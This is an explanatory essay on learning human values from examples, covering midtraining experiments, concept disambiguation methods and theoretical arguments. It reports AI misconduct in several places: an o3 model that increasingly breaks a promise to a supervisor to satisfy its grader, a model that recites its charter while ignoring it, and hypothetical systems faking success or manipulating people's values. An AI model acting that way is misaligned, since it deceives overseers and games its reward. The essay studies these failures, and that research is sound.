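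Midtraining held up better here than in the dispatcher experiment, probably because the other examples weren't ambiguous. They demonstrated the conduct that the spec called for and outnumbered the contrary ones by 49 to 1. Misconduct still rose fivefold. If the model had simply counted the evidence on each side, such a small minority would have had almost no effect.

### Why the midtraining results differ

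The benefit was harder to find in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on 230,000 about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

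On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order. The differences faded as the tests became less like the documents. In most tests of conversation, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The three did not differ significantly on average across the agent tests. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply have made the subject of AI conduct more prominent.

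Google DeepMind's interpretability team got more encouraging results in 2026 with Gemini 3 Flash. They trained it on documents describing a Gemini model with good traits, then on conversations that displayed those traits. The conversations improved its behaviour on all four safety tests, even though the tests differed considerably from the training examples, and the documents brought further gains on most of the tests. Success took many weeks, and early versions could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

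| | What the documents contained | What training followed | Effect of the documents on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Examples that follow the spec | Large, including in agents |
| Baines and colleagues | An invented charter, or profit-seeking | Ambiguous examples, with or without contrary ones | Large with ambiguous examples, mostly lost with 2 percent contrary |
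| OpenAI | Stories and articles about AI systems behaving well or badly | Reasoning training with no examples of the desired conduct | Small, and only close to the documents' subject |
| Google DeepMind | Accounts of Gemini showing good traits | Conversations showing the same traits | Positive on most tests |

Midtraining worked best when the later examples supported the documents or neither supported nor contradicted them. It did badly when later training contained even a little evidence against them. OpenAI's experiment had no examples that could connect the documents to the model's own conduct, and it included a lot of reinforcement learning aimed at other skills. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning alone might weaken the effect of midtraining.

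This explanation is tentative, because the studies also used different models, documents and tests. Nobody has yet compared all four set-ups using the same documents and changing only the training that follows. The dispatcher experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison. It supports the limited conclusion that the prior decides how a model generalises when the examples are ambiguous, but a few decisive examples can outweigh it. The same should be true of good examples. A developer who knows which two motives a model might confuse could do more with 164 cases that separate them than with thousands that don't.

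It is hard to know what a model might confuse. The Google DeepMind team wanted to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every example they wrote was reasonable, but they included too few clear requests, so "always ask" fitted the training data as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The model learned to ask all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" The team now has a language model scan batches of training data for patterns that recur too often, which can reveal problems that nobody would see in a single example.

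### Finding the rival concepts and asking which one is meant

A system can also look for rival concepts itself. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method called DivDis. Suppose a set of labelled photographs shows cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get every label right by recognising the animal or by recognising the background. Ordinary training picks one of these, usually whichever is easier to learn, and gives no sign that there was a choice. DivDis works in two stages:

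1. It trains several classifiers at once. All of them have to fit the labelled photographs, but they also have to give unrelated answers on a second set of photographs that nobody has labelled.
2. It finds the unlabelled photographs on which the classifiers disagree most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the classifier that gets the most right.

The classifiers' answers in the first stage have to be unrelated rather than opposite. If one classifier answered "camel" whenever another answered "cow", they would always disagree, but both would be using the same feature. The method therefore minimises the mutual information between the classifiers' answers. If the second set contains equal numbers of cows and camels on each background, the animal classifier's answer doesn't help predict the background classifier's, so the mutual information is zero. For two exact opposites it would be one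 bit, the maximum.

After that, a single label on a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between the two classifiers. In tests where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two methods that fine-tuned a classifier on 128. If the person mislabels one example in ten, taking the majority of three labels would reduce the chance of choosing the wrong classifier to about 3 percent.

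Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea in *CoinRun* to the agent that ran past the coin. Their agent first explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the original ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then look at one picture of success for each goal and pick one, a choice that takes a single bit of information. The agent trained further on the chosen goal.

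| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both candidate goals, without asking | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident, so standard training had taught almost nothing about the coin. One answer from a person made a clear difference, and even without it, pursuing both goals was better than settling on the wrong one. An agent can only pursue both when they don't conflict. It can pick up a coin on its way to the right, but a dispatcher can't give the same run to two crews. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, and the game had only two obvious candidate goals.

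Both methods need unlabelled cases on which the rival concepts give different answers. A system would need to see some long messages from Ana's colleagues, or short ones from strangers, to discover that "comes from an outsider" competes with "wastes the reader's time". A language model could write such messages, as CoAlign generates new cases to ask about, but only if the sender was already among its candidate explanations. And if none of its candidates matches Ana's concept, her answers will only pick out the one that best fits the messages it asked about.

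## Can human values be specified by demonstration?

In 2018 Charlie Steiner described a simple design for an AI that learns human values from examples, and explained why it would fail. One part of the system learns how the world works by predicting what happens next, without any labels. Another part learns from a few labelled examples of good behaviour to classify states of the world as good or not. The system then follows plans that it predicts will lead to states it classifies as strongly good.

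Examples underdetermine the intended concept, because many concepts fit any set of good outcomes about equally well. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, makes the more troubling point that the best explanation of the examples is "the things the humans would give as examples", which fits them better than the intended concept does. People make mistakes, so what they would give as an example sometimes differs from what they mean.

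Suppose Ana's boss sends her long, insulting emails, and she labels them "not rude" in case the boss ever sees the labels. These labels fit the concept "what Ana labels rude", but not her own concept or the default reading, both of which make the emails rude. Suppose again that the model gives each label a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake and starts with odds of a million to one, this time in favour of her real concept over "what Ana labels rude". After seven of the boss's emails, the odds would favour "what Ana labels rude", and her honest labels would not shift them back. More false labels would shift the odds further towards the wrong concept.

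This flaw would do little harm in an email filter, but it is more dangerous in a system that acts on what it has learned, because such a system could mislead people into approving of an outcome.

### Bridges that nobody labelled

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) had made a similar argument about a system that learns from examples to build bridges. If the system classifies its camera images, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Its designers can add negative examples that show a television, but they can't foresee every trick. A system that classifies states of its world model, as in Steiner's design, should do better. It could reject a trick it had never seen because its world model would contain no bridge.

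But people have to label the training examples, so "what humans label as building bridges" will always fit them at least as well as the intended concept does. Demski means this rival concept literally, as covering only the physical situations that somebody recorded and labelled to train this particular system. Negative examples can't rule it out, because the designers would have to show the system a real bridge that they hadn't labelled as one, and showing it as an example means labelling it.

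Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. The two concepts classify that bridge differently, so a person's answer shows which one they mean. However, the system would have to explain its model of the world in terms that people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

Steiner at first thought such systems lacked a separate skill, working out what someone is pointing at, which he called reference. He considered training it with a game in which an AI sees some objects and has to find the category a person would obviously have in mind. Someone could use gestures and broken Latin to teach an ancient Roman to pick out horses, because the Roman already has the concept. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, would take far more explaining. To play the game well, an AI would need a prior that makes it easy to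 point to concepts humans find obvious.

Steiner later decided that this was the wrong approach. Even a good prior fails if an unwanted concept reliably fits the data better. It would help if the AI treated the examples as someone's attempt to communicate. A person who shows it real strawberries but no plastic ones is implying that plastic ones don't count, even though a realistic one might fool that person. But the AI would then have to know that the humans are communicating, rather than the whole process that produced the examples, and telling it so is another act of reference. He concluded that an AI can't learn reference separately and has to begin by modelling humans. Such a model might not contain a single thing that is "the values", because what people judge to be good depends on context, much like what they call a heap.

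### Do models learn what the grader wants?

Steiner expected the problem to appear only in very capable systems working outside their training conditions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for a version of it in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used copies saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An automated grader had scored the model's work throughout, so the model could have learned either to do what its users and developers wanted or to do whatever the grader rewarded.

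What the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these are reversed. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise a test.

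Each copy was then given a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the copies broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
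| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise in both conditions.

The researchers also used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For a style f, they measured

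gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and another party wants the opposite − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite and the other party wants f.

The other party was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. In all three cases, the average gap over 14 coding tests grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and two of the other parties disagreed, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes. The comparison needs two opposed parties because, in preliminary tests, models that read about one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

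The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method nearly always identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

These results make Steiner's worry more credible, since a model can apparently come to follow the source of its training signal over what the signal was meant to convey. But o3 learned by making many attempts and getting a score for each, which gives a model far more chances to discover what a grader checks than a fixed set of demonstrations would. As a side effect of reading the documents, both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same model had before reading any, probably because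 the documents discussed honesty so much.

### Few concepts worth having

John Wentworth is more hopeful that a learner can find the intended concept, because he thinks some concepts fit the structure of the world better than others. An abstraction such as "tree" leaves out most details, like the position of every molecule, and keeps what helps to predict things elsewhere, including other trees. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts work this way, and many kinds of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones. On this view, a child can learn a word from a few examples because few concepts are worth having. Ana's ten labels would also be plenty if there are only a few plausible concepts to choose from.

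*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) applies this idea to human values. Neural networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" simply, such as by the activity of a single neuron. If they represent human values as simply, later training on examples might use that representation. The system would then act on real human values because their representation was the easiest available way to fit the examples.

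This works only if the examples are good enough to show that human values fit them, but too noisy to reveal how people collected them. Wentworth admits that no data may meet both conditions. If one message in five is diagnostic, Ana has to label about 35 messages to get the seven diagnostic labels needed to overcome the default reading. If one message in 50 is an insulting email from her boss, the model switches to "what Ana labels rude" after about 350. Between 35 and 350 labels, the model would have the right concept. If the boss sent one message in five, the model would never have the right concept.

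Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values simply. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that training on examples would use that representation. He put the overall chance of success at about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are personal estimates from 2020, before there was much evidence about large language models. His main worry was that people would try several training objectives and keep whichever seemed to work, which selects for systems that look well behaved.

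Ordinary words are a weak test of the hypothesis, because a model can pass by using its default reading of them. Ana's use of "rude" is a harder test, but it still only gives a familiar idea an unusual name. The hardest concepts to learn are those that few other people would find useful. Suppose Ana excused long emails from anyone who had recently been bereaved or had once helped her move house. If learners share a short list of useful concepts, that list lets a model learn ordinary words quickly, but here it would probably lead the model to settle on "wastes the reader's time" and treat Ana's exceptions as mistakes.

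If a model failed to learn Ana's concept, that wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which is about most human concepts, not all. But the failure would matter for values if people's values contain many such exceptions. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that abstractions differ across languages, cultures and academic fields, even though human brains are nearly identical in design. Marti and colleagues found competing versions of everyday animal concepts, which also suggests that people share fewer concepts than words.

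### Values about things nobody can see

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) also describes an obstacle that would remain even if a learner shared all our concepts. The argument starts from the fact that people care about more than their own experience. They want other people to be happy, not just to look happy, but they can only infer happiness and are sometimes wrong.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage, and none of the pictures show it. The person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. The pictures of another world include a news report of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. An AI that learned from these rankings might conclude that people object to news coverage of genocide, which would give it a reason to prevent the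 coverage.

Behaviour has the same limitation. Imagine a perfectly rational person whose values are the sum of two parts:

u = f(things the person can affect) + g(the happiness of strangers the person can never affect).

The second part is the same whatever the person does, so it never changes a choice. Someone who cares deeply about those strangers will act exactly like someone who doesn't care at all, so no number of demonstrations will show the difference. People could still say they care, which is an advantage of words over demonstrations.

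Some of the things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it isn't clear what an AI should do. An AI that adopts the person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but if it uses a more accurate one, the thing the person cares about may not be in it. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, which is to work out what, if anything, in the real world corresponds to the things in a person's mental model.

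Ana's concept is easier because she can see everything she labels, but it still has the problem to some degree. If her underlying objection is to senders who don't care about her time, her labels are guesses about the senders' attitudes. A model could learn to recognise emails that seem considerate, and a sender who knew this could write one without caring about her time.

### Telling values from mistakes

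Suppose Ana complains about long emails but stays up late reading every one to the end. She may lack self-control, or she may enjoy them more than she admits. To learn her values from her behaviour, a system has to decide which of her actions are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R. The table gives four explanations that predict all of Ana's behaviour equally well.

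| What Ana wants | How she acts on it |
| --- | --- |
| To sleep enough and miss nothing important | Sensibly, except for poor self-control at night |
| The exact opposite | By getting everything backwards |
| To do, at each moment, precisely what she does | By taking the greatest immediate reward |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |

Watching Ana in more situations wouldn't help, because each explanation can cover whatever she does there. Preferring simple explanations, which solves many similar problems, doesn't solve this one. The complexity K of something is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short extra program can generate Ana's behaviour from any explanation that fits, so the explanation's K can't be much below K(behaviour). The last two explanations in the table are little more than a record of the behaviour, so their K is not much above K(behaviour),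 which makes them about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. The first has to specify real wants and real weaknesses, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex. The second is about as complex as the first, since it only adds a minus sign to the wants and another to the planner.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because K depends on the programming language and nobody has precisely defined what makes a language reasonable. The conclusion is that a system needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

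A language model starts with more than a preference for simplicity. Its training text is full of people calling one another weak-willed, confused or biased, so it may pick up the usual assumptions. Those assumptions would rule out the strange explanations in the table, but part of what the model concludes about Ana's values would then come from its prior, however much of her behaviour it saw. The risk of error is greatest for people with unusual values, because the model may take something they do on purpose for a mistake.

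### When the human teaches on purpose

People who know that a machine is learning from them can deliberately teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning. The robot should satisfy the human's desires without adopting them, so if it learns that people want coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee rather than want some itself.

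Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour and assumes that the person acts as well as possible, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show that acting this way is often a poor way to teach. Suppose Ana values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The table is calculated from these numbers.

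| Ana makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

If Ana were alone, she would make two paperclips. But the robot would infer from this that she probably much prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 but gains 3.2 from the robot's better choice. This works even if the robot assumes she is acting as though alone, because it would then take one of each to mean that she values the two equally. She should do the same whenever she values a paperclip at between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

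Teaching on purpose also helps with Steiner's problem. The robot treats an example as a clue from someone who knows the goal, so it doesn't need to copy the process that produced the examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduced a much faster way to solve such games, which made larger problems solvable. In those problems, the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human ended up better off.

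The game addresses Armstrong and Mindermann's objection by assuming something about how the human acts, which they said any solution would need to do. Malik and colleagues no longer require the human to be fully rational, but the robot still needs some account of how the human's goals lead to actions. If that account is wrong, the robot may treat the human's mistake as a lesson. The game also assumes that the human knows the reward function from the start. Ana knows fairly well what she finds rude, though even she might change her mind while labelling. But people teaching their values would often still be working them out. As Steiner pointed out, the designers also have to tell the robot which part of the world is the human.

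### Does understanding values solve the problem?

Much of this theory dates from before language models could discuss ethics sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had made part of the problem look easier. He was criticising arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

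GPT-4 usually did what people meant. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones, about as reliably as an average person in Barnett's view. He thought this came close to what MIRI had called value identification, or finding a function that rates how good any outcome is. He distinguished this from merely understanding values, because an AI that understood them might lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gave answers that anyone could inspect.

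The reply was that MIRI had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. As Soares put it, "the hard bit is in making it care." Barnett agreed that motivation was a separate problem and said that GPT-4 hadn't solved it. He claimed that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that one now looked easier. The record he quotes partly supports both sides. A 2017 MIRI research agenda says that writing out people's intentions for a machine is implausible even for simple tasks, and that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language models to become so capable so early.

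Experiments have since shown that a model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. The dispatcher model that Baines and colleagues trained could still recite its charter after it had mostly stopped following it. The late version of o3 could recall that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and broke its promise anyway. Neither result contradicts Barnett's narrower claim. If a model already has a good idea of human values, demonstrations have to get it to act on those values rather than teach them from scratch. Examples that fit a rival motive equally well can't do that reliably.

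Barnett's standard was also the judgment of an average person. A model that met it would handle most of Ana's email well but fail on the diagnostic cases. He anticipated the objection that average human judgment may not be good enough to prevent a catastrophe, and called it unreasonable to require judgment that good. Whether it is unreasonable depends on how much power the system has and how hard it pursues what it has learned.

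### Where the comparison with one word breaks down

When values are taught by example, as with Ana's word, the learner starts from a default reading and the result depends on which cases the teacher chooses. But teaching values raises difficulties that teaching a single word doesn't.

**Conflicts between values.** Applying Ana's word takes only a yes or a no, but values such as honesty and kindness can conflict, and a system then has to know how much each matters. A demonstration shows which value mattered more, but not how much more. When Ana is working alone, making two paperclips shows only that she values a paperclip at more than 0.5. Seven well-chosen comparisons could locate one weight to within a percentage point, since 2^7 is 128, and each further value would need its own weight. This assumes the weights are the same in every situation. If what people judge to be good depends on context,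 as Steiner argues, there may be no fixed weights to find. The forum post *The AI is the model* likewise attributes the difficulty of value learning to the lack of a "One True Utility Function".

**Changing values.** Ana can settle on her labels before she tests the model, and her filter will have little influence on what she finds rude later. Human values, however, keep changing, and many people would say that some of the changes have been improvements. A system that learned today's values perfectly might hinder further improvement. It might also change people's values itself, either by accident or because it is easier to make people satisfied than to produce good outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one sign of manipulation is that a system pushes people into situations where they act very badly by their own standards, but applying this test requires knowing those standards.

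Ana is the authority on what she finds rude, so she is right when she and the model disagree about her meaning, but no one person has that authority over human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to put values into a machine from the question of which values to put there. For the second, he proposes looking for principles that treat people fairly and that people with different beliefs could widely support. More demonstrations wouldn't settle which values to choose. If the demonstrators disagree, pooling their examples may produce a concept that none of them holds, and weighting some people's examples more heavily already involves deciding whose values count.

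**Strong optimisation.** Ana's model sorts messages that other people wrote, whereas an agent with values looks for the actions that score highest and may find some unlike anything in its examples. A commenter on Steiner's earlier essay *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagines an AI with superhuman engineering skill that has studied millions of good and bad burritos. The AI might make a burrito containing a tiny self-replicating machine or a newly invented poison. That burrito would resemble the good examples more than the bad ones, because no burrito in either group contained such a thing.

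The danger grows with the number of options a system considers, even if its concept doesn't get worse. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the concept and gets the highest possible score despite being disastrous. A system that compares 100 random plans has a 0.01 percent chance of finding such a plan. With a million plans the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million it is over 99.99 percent. A test on ordinary cases would almost certainly miss the flaw.

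Small errors aren't always this dangerous. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the error's standard deviation is half that of the true value. Then, on average, 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80 percent, of a high-scoring plan's advantage is real, however many plans the system compares. The danger depends on whether the errors include rare, extreme ones, and a handful of demonstrations can't reveal that. In the same discussion, the essay's author replied that a system might learn what makes burritos safe if it could also see what happens to the people who eat them.
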